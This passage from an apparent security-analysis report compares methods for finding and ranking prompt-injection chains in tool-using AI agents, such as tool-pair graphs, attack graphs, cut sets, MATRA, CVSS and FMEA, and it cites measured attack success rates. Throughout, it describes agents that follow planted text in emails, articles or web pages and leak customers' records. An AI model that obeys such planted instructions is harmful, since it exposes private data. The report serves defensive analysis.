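Analysts can check tools two at a time, which keeps each tool distinct. For each ordered pair, the analyst asks whether the first call can enable the second. Software can then join the qualifying pairs into longer paths. Twenty tools form 380 ordered pairs, or 400 if a tool may follow itself, and a twenty-first tool adds about 40.

*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 914 simulated tools from 30 services. A language model lists each tool's preconditions, effects and possible harms. It then draws an arrow from one tool to another if an effect of the first could satisfy a precondition of the second. For example, creating a document satisfies a sharing tool's need for a document to share, but reading a document does not satisfy its need for permission to change who has access. The resulting HarmFlow graph has 29,367 arrows, about 3.5%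 of the possible ordered pairs.

X-AgentRed starts with a harm, picks a tool that could cause it, and follows the graph's arrows backwards from that tool at random, up to a fixed length. The model then writes an innocent user request and a starting situation in which following the path might cause the harm, and the agent under test tries to carry out the request. In one case, a user asked the agent to reconcile a disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The twelve-step path ran through payment, order and ticket records and ended in a Slack channel that the company shared with an outside collections firm. The agent posted the customer's contact details, purchases and refunds there.

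Pairs of tools are easy to check, but the number of paths built from them multiplies with each added tool. If every tool in the HarmFlow graph had the average of 32 outgoing arrows, there would be nearly a billion paths of five tools. Jung and colleagues therefore tried only a sample, and paths outside the sample may still be dangerous.

Joining pairs can also produce paths that don't work. An arrow means that the first tool can satisfy one of the second tool's preconditions, but the path may leave others unmet. When an agent gets stuck at such a step, X-AgentRed corrects the tool's preconditions and rebuilds the earlier part of the path. Of the failed paths it repaired this way, 15.5% then led to harm.

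A missing arrow is a worse error. In the damage-report chain, the agent calls `fetch_page` after `read_record`, but a customer's record supplies nothing that `fetch_page` needs. An analyst who looks only at preconditions could leave out this arrow and miss the exit. The record's contents can still reach the address that `fetch_page` requests, because both calls share a working text. Under the worst-case assumption, the analyst should join any two calls that the agent can make from the same controlled working text. This rule excludes few pairs within a single agent, so the method saves more work in systems where several agents have separate working texts and narrow connections between them.

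Jung and colleagues acknowledge that adding or changing a tool also requires new checks of the arrows it affects in the graph. Adding one tool to their 914 creates 1,828 new ordered pairs.

### Abilities that an attacker keeps

An attack graph shows which conditions let an attacker achieve further ones. Different routes can meet at the same node, unlike the branches of a tree. If every combination of the attacker's abilities has its own node, twenty abilities could require $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, nodes. The analyst can avoid this by assuming that the attacker never loses an ability once gained. A single list of the abilities gained is then enough, and it is complete after at most twenty additions. The earlier procedure for marking controlled working texts relies on the same assumption, since no step removes a mark.

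*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) generates attack graphs for groups of agents. It extends MulVAL, a tool for computer networks that takes facts and rules written in the logic language Datalog. The facts record which agents communicate, which language model each one uses, where the agents connect to the internet and which safeguards are missing. The rules define what an attacker can achieve from these facts, and each conclusion can trigger further rules. No rule withdraws a conclusion, so the attacker keeps every ability gained.

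The first example is a trip planner with three agents. The first agent extracts the destination from a request, the second researches it on the web, and the third writes the itinerary. An attacker adds an instruction to the request telling the system to prefer a particular travel blog. Hidden text on the blog recommends a place the attacker chose, and the itinerary sends the traveller there. In the attack graph, prompt injection at the first agent leads to excessive use of the web by the second, and then to misinformation from the third.

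The assumption that an agent never loses an ability can make a working control look useless. Suppose the company disables all three exits once the agent has read a record. The agent can send data out before it reads a record, and it has the record afterwards. An analyst who keeps both abilities on the list will conclude that the agent can leak the record, even though the rule prevents this. To represent the rule correctly, the analyst must treat "can send data out while a record is in the working text" as a single ability. This error adds false paths without hiding real ones, but it could lead the company to reject a good safeguard.

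Even a compact graph can contain a huge number of routes. Gandhi and colleagues list attack paths by copying a path each time it branches, so the list can still grow exponentially. They leave the method's performance on larger systems to future work. ATAG also has a label for communication through long-term memory, which would suit the help articles. However, the rules in both of its examples don't depend on the type of communication, so they treat an article retrieved weeks later the same as a message passed on immediately.

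### How many steps are enough?

The analyst could also ignore chains beyond a certain length, much as Doshi and colleagues limited the size of the cases that Alloy searched. For twenty tools, stopping at three calls instead of five reduces the number of sequences from 3,368,420 to 8,420, but this is safe only if the important chains have no more than three calls.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) provides some evidence on how far errors travel. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. A language model read each transcript and recorded where the first relevant error entered, each point where the agents reused the resulting false information, and where the failure became visible. The median number of recorded hops from the error to the visible failure was five, with a range of two to eight.

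Each of these hops runs from one use of a false belief to the next, and an agent can take many steps in between, so the result does not support a limit of five tool calls. In the 88 runs where Wang and colleagues could count the steps of the transcript, the median distance was 5.5 steps and the longest was 126, so half of these failures extended beyond five steps. The median was 5 steps in one system and 18 in the other.

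None of these failures involved an attacker. They began with mistakes, such as a poor decision or an invented fact, whereas an attacker can look for a shorter route. Wang and colleagues also did not have people check how consistently the model identified the hops. Their study is better evidence that mistakes can stay hidden for a long time than of how long injection chains are.

X-AgentRed's results are another reason not to set a low limit on path length. For each of the four agents that Jung and colleagues tested, at least half of the harmful paths had eight or more planned steps. The longest had twelve, but the search had a length limit. Many of the steps were ordinary parts of the user's task, and longer paths did not consistently cause more harm.

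The parcel company's two chains show why the choice of unit matters. The damage-report chain takes five calls to get the records out, three of them to `read_record`. An attacker satisfied with one record would need only three calls, and the minimal cut set would be the same. A limit of four calls would exclude the original chain but include the shorter version. The help-article chain needs four calls: `save_article`, then `search_articles`, `read_record` and `reply_in_chat` in a later session. An analyst who looks at one session at a time will miss it whatever the call limit. It is more useful to limit the analysis by how many times planted text or private data moves to a new place, with a separate limit on the number of sessions.

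### Stopping at the costliest losses

Starting from a particular loss removes many sequences. If a planted email is in the working text and the company considers only leaked records, it can exclude the 5,676 of the 9,330 sequences in which the agent never uses an exit after reading a record. The company could also analyse only its most serious losses in this much detail, as Mylius suggests for STPA.

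The drawback is that the analyst no longer looks for routes to other losses. An article that tells customers to pay a false delivery fee involves no records, so it would not appear in this analysis. Each payment might be small, but thousands of customers could read the article. The company also has to decide which losses are serious before it knows how they could happen, so it may underestimate one that an attacker can easily repeat.

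### From paths on paper to paths that work

All these methods produce paths that look possible from descriptions, diagrams or rules, but some will fail when an agent tries them. Reading a tool's code gives stronger evidence than reading its description. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) automates this with a program called MCP-BiFlow, which traces data through a server from the model's arguments to sensitive operations, such as running a command, and from outside sources into the results that the model reads. For `fetch_page`, the first trace would show that the model chooses where the request goes, and the second that the result contains a stranger's text.

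| Study | Candidates | Confirmed | How the researchers confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 5,666 tools | 1,062 tools | They ran the tools and checked the records of what happened. |
| Hou and colleagues | 549 clusters of suspicious data flows | 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers | They reviewed the candidates by hand. |
| Jung and colleagues | 1,000 scenarios | 192 harmful outcomes | Agents acted in a simulation, and two language models judged the results. |

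The three sets of numbers measure different things, so dividing confirmed cases by candidates would not show which method is most accurate. Hou and colleagues, for example, report both clusters and paths, which are different units.

The 4,604 tools that Zhao and colleagues did not confirm are not necessarily safe. About 30% of the servers required accounts with outside services that were hard to obtain, and others needed complicated software or did not run reliably. Running a tool confirms only that it has a capability, so the researchers also built ten complete chains to test whether the capabilities would combine. Nine of the chains combined tools from different servers, and one used a single server. The researchers planted instructions in a web page or email, asked an agent in the programming environment Cursor to fetch it, and let the agent act without approval.

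Nine of the ten chains sent private data to the intended recipient at least once in ten attempts, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded overall. The most successful chain fetched a web page, read a local file and sent it by Gmail. The one that never worked had to read a work plan and put it in the name of a folder in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues attribute its failure to how unrelated its tools were. Grouping by capability does not show this difference, since both chains have one tool of each kind. When they tried the same Gmail chain with other models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never leaked the file, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did.

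MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, and then searched 15,452 server repositories for new ones. It can miss a tool if it fails to recognise how the server makes that tool available, and 32 of 100 Python projects that Hou and colleagues inspected used unusual or mixed arrangements. MCP-BiFlow also examines one server at a time, so it could show that `fetch_page` returns a stranger's text, but not that the same agent can read customers' records.

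Jung and colleagues tested whole paths, but a language model generated the tools' responses, so a real service might have behaved differently. Their count also depends heavily on the two models used as judges. They counted an outcome as harmful only if both models labeled it harmful, which gave 192 cases. Requiring only one model to do so would have given 431.

Gandhi and colleagues attacked the trip planner and an email responder with five agents, and ATAG's graphs included all the attacks they demonstrated. However, they had written rules to describe those attacks, so the result shows that ATAG can represent a known chain but is weak evidence that it would find an unknown one. If nobody has written a rule for text passing through a help article, the graph will not contain that step.

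A successful test proves that a path exists, but a test may fail only because the tester chose the wrong words or model. The parcel company should therefore remove a path from its list only for a reason that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. For example, the analyst can delete $E_1MRX_3$ if the company's software cannot move a case from email to the chat window, but not because the agent ignored a hundred planted emails.

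## How can chains be ranked without probabilities?

The parcel company can't close twelve chains at once, so its analyst must choose which to close first. Engineers normally multiply the probabilities of the events in each minimal cut set, but nobody has those figures for an attacker's next email or the model's response to it. The analyst can still rank chains by the structure of the tree, or ask experts to grade each step on a coarse scale.

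### Counting barriers

A list of minimal cut sets is useful even without probabilities, and *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* treats it as a separate, qualitative result. Analysts commonly start with the shortest sets, because those require fewer things to go wrong. But all twelve of the parcel company's sets have four events, so they can't be ranked by length.

Events are a poor thing to count anyway when some of them cost the attacker almost nothing. An outsider can bring about $E_1$ by sending an email, and under the worst-case assumption $M$ always occurs. It is better to count barriers, meaning the controls that have to fail before a chain can run. Suppose the company adds three:

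- Software limits `read_record` to the customer whose case is open.
- Software blocks any email that contains the record of someone other than the recipient.
- Staff approve each help article before the agent can retrieve it.

Any of them might fail. An attacker could forge a sender's address, disguise a record so that the email check misses it, or plant text that looks harmless to a busy employee.

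The next table sorts the chains by the number of barriers in their way. As before, the planted text arrives in an email ($E_1$), an article ($E_2$) or a web page ($E_3$). The agent reads a record from outside the case ($R_1$) or the record of the case's own customer ($R_2$). The record then leaves by email ($X_1$), in a requested address ($X_2$) or in an image link ($X_3$).

| Barriers | Minimal cut sets |
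|---|---|
| One | $E_1MR_1X_2$, $E_1MR_1X_3$, $E_3MR_1X_2$, $E_3MR_1X_3$, $E_2MR_2X_2$, $E_2MR_2X_3$ |
| Two | $E_1MR_1X_1$, $E_3MR_1X_1$, $E_2MR_1X_2$, $E_2MR_1X_3$, $E_2MR_2X_1$ |
| Three | $E_2MR_1X_1$ |

The only barrier in the damage-report chain ($E_3MR_1X_2$) is a software rule, and the only one in the help-article chain ($E_2MR_2X_3$) is a person reading articles. Counting barriers ranks the two chains equally, although one barrier may be much stronger than the other.

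An analyst can rank some pairs of chains without judging how strong each barrier is. If one chain's barriers include all of another's, the first chain can't be more likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities are. For example, suppose planted text on a web page makes the agent leak a stranger's record. If the agent emails the record out, the attack has to get past both the record limit and the email check. If the record leaves in a web address the agent requests, the attack has to get past only the record limit, so this chain ranks at least as high. Many pairs can't be ranked this way, including the damage-report and help-article chains.

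Counting barriers also overstates the protection when one fault can defeat two of them. Suppose the record limit and the email check both look up customers' addresses in the same database, which still lists an address that a customer gave up and an attacker now owns. The attacker can open a case as that customer and receive the record by email, so one bad entry defeats both controls. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem, monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. If the parcel company uses a second copy of its model to screen the first copy's replies, the analyst should count the two as one barrier until there is evidence that they fail separately.

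An analyst can also count how many minimal cut sets each event appears in. Preventing the event with the highest count removes the most chains. $M$ appears in all twelve sets, $R_1$ in nine, $E_2$ in six, each exit in four, and $E_1$, $E_3$ and $R_2$ in three each. PTC's software manual page *Fussell-Vesely Importance* describes a more refined version of this count, which normally weights the sets by probability.

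These counts depend on how the analyst drew the tree. Before the analyst split $R$ in two, each entry appeared in three of the nine sets. Afterwards, the article route appeared in twice as many sets as either of the other entries, although the agent was the same. A high count is a good reason to examine an event, but it is weak evidence that the event matters more than events with lower counts.

### MATRA's grades

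Expert grades can separate chains that look alike in the tree. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues adapt a risk assessment guide from NIST, the American standards institute, to agents. The analyst maps the system's data flows and lists its assets, such as databases and passwords. The system's owner then grades how badly a loss of each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability would hurt the business. "Low" means limited damage and an easy recovery. "Moderate" means noticeable damage that takes effort and extra resources to repair. "High" means major disruption, or serious damage to finances or reputation, with a long or impossible recovery.

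For each serious impact, the analyst draws an attack tree with four levels.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impact scenario | The loss at the root | Customers' data leaves the company |
| Objective | Something the attacker must achieve, along with every other objective | Make the model follow planted text |
| Technique | A general way to achieve the objective | Indirect prompt injection |
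| Vector | The technique as it would work in this system | Instructions in a support email |

The grading starts with the vectors. The analyst compares the attacker's ability with the skill that the vector requires, and then grades how likely the vector is to succeed against the existing controls. A lookup table combines the two into a likelihood of low, moderate or high. Within each objective, the analyst keeps the highest likelihood, because the attacker will take the easiest route. Across objectives, the analyst keeps the lowest, because all of them must succeed:

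$$L = \min_{\text{objectives}} \; \max_{\text{vectors}} \; L(\text{vector})$$

A second table combines this likelihood with the impact.

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |

### An agent for a booking platform

Van hamme and colleagues tried the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. They imagined a developer who runs an online booking platform alone and lets the agent answer customers' emails. The agent can run commands on the developer's computer, open web pages, send messages and query the live database. They derived nine impact scenarios, eight of them high-impact, and worked through three in detail.

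| Scenario | Cause | Score at first | Score with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' data leaves | A malicious customer | 9 | 9 with a network sandbox, 3 with an email allow-list and cleaned output |
| The database stops responding | A competitor | 9 | 3 with limits on queries |
| Booking records become wrong | The model's own mistake | 6 | 3 with read-only access |

In the customer-data scenario, a customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. The agent queries other customers' records and can send them out with a command, by email, or in an image address that the developer's Telegram app loads automatically. The sandbox runs the agent's commands in a container with no network connection, so they can't send the data out. But the tool that sends emails and Telegram messages runs outside the container, so the score stays at 9. An allow-list restricts who can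 receive email, and a filter removes addresses containing data from the agent's replies. With both in place, all three routes are rated low, and the score falls to 3. The likelihood of injection stays high because the agent has to read customers' emails.

In the second scenario, the developer asks the agent to research a web page that contains planted text. The text makes the agent run a query that pairs every booking with every other booking, which ties up the database and takes the platform down for everyone. A time limit on queries, a check of their estimated cost and a cap on connections reduce the score to 3. The sandbox doesn't help because the agent needs access to the database to do its work.

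The third has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the agent writes a query that leaves out "unpaid". The query also cancels paid bookings, customers get false cancellation notices, and the payment software attempts refunds. Read-only access to the database prevents this, but it also prevents the cancellations the developer wanted.

This scenario scores 6 only because Van hamme and colleagues make an exception to the ordinary lookup table. The model's mistake has a moderate likelihood and no control reduces it. The table would grade that combination as high, which would raise the score to 9, but they cap the grade at moderate. This is sensible, because the absence of a control does not make the model err more often. Each node in the tree shows its grades, so a reader who disagrees can find the decision there.

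### Closing two exits out of three

The same rules give the parcel company's leak a score of 9 if its impact, the injection and all three exits are rated high. If the company closes the email and image exits completely, the score is still 9, because it depends on the highest likelihood among the exits and the third is still high. As the tree showed, that is right for an attacker who knows about the third exit. But the score is a discouraging measure of progress, because the company could work for months without changing it. An agent with twenty open exits also scores the same as an agent with one, although the attacker has more to try and the company has more to fix.

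Van hamme and colleagues anticipate this objection. They recommend considering the full attack surface, or total exposure across all feasible vectors, alongside the score for the easiest path. This could show that a system has several comparable routes, but they give no formula or score for the attack surface. They accept that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact, and leave a formal treatment to later work. The rule for objectives errs toward overestimating risk, because two moderately likely steps are usually less likely to both succeed than either is to succeed alone. The parcel company could at least report, beside the 9, how many exits are still graded high, so that closing two would change the report.

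### Scores borrowed from known vulnerabilities

Grades from one company's experts are hard to compare with another's. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) instead applies the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. Nagaraja and Bahsi studied a healthcare assistant that answers patients and clinicians. They drew attack-defence trees, which are attack trees with countermeasures attached to the nodes. The roots were interference with medical procedures, leaks of health records and loss of access to those records.

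For each leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi found a published software flaw that resembled the attack and reused its exploitability score:

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The exploitability score depends on the attack vector (how close the attacker must get to the system), the attack's complexity, the privileges required and whether a user has to do something. A higher score means an easier attack, and the maximum is 3.89. An OR gate takes the highest score beneath it, and an AND gate takes the lowest. A path consists of preconditions followed by an execution step, and its score is the lower of their two scores. Severity counts only at the root, so a step that leads to several losses has the same exploitability score in each tree.

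In the prompt injection branch, the attacker first needs control of the channel that carries users' prompts. Any of five preconditions is enough.

| Precondition | Exploitability | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's account | 2.84 | Low |
| Hijack a user's computer | 3.89 | Low |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 | Low |
| Steal a key to the system | 2.07 | Low |
| Intercept a user's web session | 2.22 | High |

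The easiest scores 3.89, as do the execution step (direct or indirect injection) and the path. Interference with medical procedures adds 3.60 for its impact, so the base score is 7.5 out of 10 after rounding up.

The execution step gets low complexity if most of the preconditions have low complexity, and high complexity otherwise, including when there is a tie. Suppose the only precondition were hijacking a computer, which has low complexity. The path would score 3.89. If the attacker then found a way to intercept web sessions, which has high complexity, the tie would give the execution step high complexity and the path's score would fall to 2.22. The base score would drop from 7.5 to 5.9, even though the attacker could still hijack the computer as before.

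Giving an attacker an extra option can't make an attack harder. Here the tie rule, which Nagaraja and Bahsi call conservative, makes the system look safer than it is. The published score for injection is unaffected because four of the five preconditions have low complexity. An analyst could avoid the problem altogether by scoring each precondition with its own execution step and keeping the highest result.

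A larger problem is that the branch makes indirect injection depend on the same five preconditions. An outsider who plants text in a medical knowledge base doesn't need to hijack a user or intercept a session, and neither does the stranger who emails the parcel company. This affects the comparison of defences, which is the main use of the scores. The last column below shows the base score recalculated, assuming that indirect injection needs none of the five preconditions and that its exploitability stays at 3.89 until a defence changes the execution step.

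| Defences | Published base score | Base score if indirect injection needs no compromised channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Protect users' computers | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Guard the execution step only | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Under the published scores, stronger logins, protected devices and encrypted sessions rank above defenses at the injection step, such as keeping instructions and data in separate fields. The correction reverses this order. A hospital that followed the published ranking could spend its budget on securing user accounts and remain just as vulnerable to a poisoned document.

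Thirteen of the 15 branches in the three trees also tie, with a base score of 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that the scores were bound to cluster because they chose serious attacks that work over a network, assumed no defences and gave each loss a single high impact. They tell readers to pay more attention to how a defence changes a path's score and to where in the tree the effort lies. That is a fair reply about the ties, but it makes including the right preconditions in the tree more important.

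### Severity times occurrence times detection

Logs and alerts don't improve a CVSS score, because they don't make an attack harder to carry out. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) does give credit for detection. It works upwards from the parts of a system, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes it as a study of how each part could fail, why, and with what effects. NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods while it avoided numerical risk analysis.

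To rank the failures, a team usually calculates a risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

$S$ is the severity of the effect, $O$ is how likely the failure is to occur, and $D$ is how likely it is to escape detection beforehand, as *Fuzzy Risk Evaluation in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* defines them. In the procedure that *Combining FMEA with DEMATEL models to solve production process problems* sets out, the team discusses each failure and agrees on scores from 1 to 10. The parcel company's team might produce these:

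| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a customer's record to a stranger | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| The agent tells a customer about a new delivery date too late | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |

Ranking by the product of the three scores makes a leak of personal data and a missed parcel equally urgent, because both score 60. If the team raises the detection score for late notices from 4 to 5, their product rises to 75 and they rank above the leak. Twenty-four combinations of the three scores give a product of 60.

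Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are only ranks. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compares them to a doctor's scale of improvement from 1 to 5, where a 4 is better than a 2 but not necessarily twice as good. If the parcel company relabelled its top severity grade from 10 to 20, the grades would stay in the same order, but the leak's product would double to 120 and the tie would disappear. The ranking therefore depends partly on which numbers someone chose as labels. Taking the highest or lowest grade, as Van hamme and colleagues do within their trees, avoids this problem because it uses only the order.

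People who rank risks by multiplying scores know about the problem. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on safety checks in radiotherapy, relies on this method but lists its faults. One is that multiplying can give too much weight to middling scores, so a larger product may not mean a higher risk. The report concludes that the product, though meant for ranking risks, is "not reliably suited for prioritization".

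In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) objects to the detection score in particular, because making a hazard easier to detect reduces the product without making the hazard less severe. For an agent, detection prevents the leak if software holds a suspicious email before sending it, but not if staff find the email in a log afterwards. The occurrence score is also hard to assign, since an attack that has never happened may happen every day once someone publishes it.

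Some adaptations of FMEA to AI end up using severity alone. The criticality version of FMEA ranks failures by severity and probability. In an example from *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a catastrophic failure with a "low but non-zero" chance still receives an extreme score. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) adapted FMEA to sort alerts about an agent that checks accounting documents. They defined scores for severity, probability and exposure, but used only severity in their experiment because the other two depend on where a company deploys the agent.

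Their rules sent 243 of 10,453 findings to people and the rest to automatic tracking. Of those 243, 220 came from a fault in the test simulator, which had counted hidden files as documents the agent should have processed. Sorting by severity reduced the number of findings people received by a factor of about 43, but it didn't show which of them were real.

### Risk matrices and the case for coarse scales

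A risk matrix is a grid that converts a frequency grade and a severity grade into a risk level, as MATRA does in its last step. Krisper lists 24 problems with such methods and repeats an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox. One fuel leak loses an ounce five times an hour, and another loses ten pounds once a week. On an American military matrix, both could count as frequent, so the small leak is rated medium and the large one high. But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one. By the same arithmetic, an agent that leaked one customer's record five times an hour would leak 840 a week, yet it could rank below an agent that leaked 160 records once a week.

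Cox also warned that a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing when more frequent harms tend to be less severe. An agent's losses may well follow this pattern, with many small errors and an occasional large theft. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* found that public health researchers had taken little practical notice of this warning in the six years after its publication.

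Krisper would abandon matrices and have analysts estimate ranges and probability distributions in real units. The fuel example supports his approach where someone can count the losses. For a planted email that nobody has sent yet, the analyst would have to guess the distribution, and the guess could look more precise than it is. Van hamme and colleagues defend their scales as deliberately coarse, with a grade at every node that others can audit. If the company's security officer thinks the image exit should be graded moderate, they can change the grade and see whether the score changes.

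This is a good argument for the grades, but not for combining them into one number. In MATRA, a high likelihood of a low impact scores 3, and so does a low likelihood of a high impact. The customer-data scenario scores 3 after its controls, the same as a frequent but trivial nuisance. The parcel company can keep the grades but report impact and likelihood separately, and deal with high-impact losses first, much as Leveson and Thomas rank STPA results by their losses.

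| Method | What the analyst needs | What the ranking justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Counting barriers | The minimal cut sets and a list of controls that fail separately | Ranking one chain at least as high as another if the other faces all the same barriers and more |
| Counting events | The minimal cut sets | Choosing which events to examine first, for this drawing of the tree |
| *MATRA* | A map of data flows, the owner's impact grades and expert grades for each vector | Sorting losses into broad bands and finding the objective that holds each score down |
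| CVSS in attack-defence trees | A similar published flaw for each leaf | Comparing defences on one path, if the attacker really needs every precondition |
| FMEA product | Three scores from 1 to 10 for each failure | No order by the product alone; the severity scores can show which failures to review first |
| Risk matrix | A frequency grade and a severity grade for each loss | A rough first sorting, with a separate check of frequent small losses |

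## Can measured attack rates supply the missing probabilities?

Developers now publish attack success rates, the share of test attacks that reach their goal. Each rate describes one version of a model facing one collection of attacks, and it can change a lot with the attacker's skill, the number of tries, the tools and the task. For Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, a single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time on one benchmark. The parcel company's analyst could use 0.002 as the missing probability of $M$, the event in which the model follows planted text, and multiply along the branches, as engineers do with pumps and valves. But the probability for the company's own agent could be very different.

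### What the percentage counts

Some testers report the share of all attacks that succeeded. Others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked within a set number of tries. If testers send 100 different emails to each of ten agents, and one email fools one agent, the first rate is 0.1% and the second is 10%, counting each agent as one scenario.

Anthropic used the first method when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension. An automated attacker combining techniques already known to work had 100 attempts in each environment, and Anthropic reported the share of attacks that succeeded. It warned that even a 1% rate represents "meaningful risk".

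Attack success rates also depend on the agent's tools. In results Anthropic published in February, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Neither figure applies to the parcel company's agent, which doesn't write code or use a graphical interface.

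### Rates from the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Several recent cards include results from a benchmark of indirect injections from the security firm Gray Swan. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once within 15 attempts. The Anthropic figures come from its Opus 5 card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

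| Model | Who published the figure | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice in the table, with a rate of 27.0% in OpenAI's test and 20.0% in the other company's. The two companies may have used different selections of attacks or different settings. OpenAI's selection had 1,810 attacks across coding, computer use and tool use, with goals such as stealing data or making payments. Because Sol's rate differed between the tests, the table doesn't show that Astra is four times as vulnerable as Opus 5. The two can be roughly compared through Sol, since Opus 5's rate was a tenth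 of Sol's in one test and Astra's was about a third of Sol's in the other.

OpenAI also runs its own test, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red writes the injections. Indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% of the time against Astra. At 0.21% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is at most 3.15%, whether or not the attempts are independent. Astra's 8.5% on the Gray Swan benchmark is well above that limit, so the Gray Swan attacks must have been harder for it to resist. One likely reason is that OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red.

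The two tests can also rank models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's test, the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, failed slightly less often than Sol, at 3.32% and 2.94%. Anthropic found them less robust than Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark. A company choosing between Sol and Luna could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which test it used. TechRepublic also points out that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in a deployed product.

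Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says it did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test reported. It also refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested as coding and computer-use agents. That matters to the parcel company because an attacker can ask for a stranger's record in the chat window without planting text for the agent to find. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, Haiku did worse than Anthropic's larger models, mostly when it operated a graphical interface.

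A measured attack rate of zero can also be misleading. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title on a test in which no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. They were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

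### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many papers test a defence with a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attackers who could adjust to each one, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found success rates near zero for most of them. In a competition with over 500 participants, people defeated all 12.

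The defences were no weaker in the second set of tests. The original rates came from tests with attackers who did not know what defences they faced, and an analyst who entered one of those near-zero rates in a tree would have badly underestimated the chance of a successful attack.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, examined how much the attacker's ability matters. They used 80 task pairs from the AgentDojo benchmark, each consisting of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Their most effective method was Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one model writes several injections, a second scores the target's responses, and the first improves the most promising injections. An attacker using TAP only needs to be able to send the target text and observe what it does.

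Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 4.7% of the time when GPT-5 itself wrote a single injection meant to work across many tasks, and 0.4% of the time when the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote it. A tester using only GPT-5-mini would therefore have judged GPT-5 almost twelve times as safe. Some of that apparent safety arose because, before Hofer and colleagues adjusted its instructions, GPT-5-mini often refused to write an attack and sometimes wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them.

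Some attacks work against one model but not another. Injections that claimed to be urgent orders from an administrator often worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, at the first attempt, but GPT-5 mostly ignored them and carried on with the user's task. The injections that worked on GPT-5 were written to fit the task it was already doing. Another method uses the target model's internal workings to search for strings of odd-looking tokens that work against it. When Hofer and colleagues tried strings found using Qwen3-4B on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. Attackers who can't experiment on their target model are therefore at a disadvantage.

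An outsider attacking the parcel company falls somewhere in between. They can email the real agent as often as they like and, if the model's name is public, rent the same model to practise on. But TAP's attacking model received the target's tool calls after each attempt, while the outsider sees only the replies. A rate measured with that feedback may overstate this outsider's chances, though someone who guesses the agent's tools could build a copy and see its tool calls.

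### From three steps to one chain

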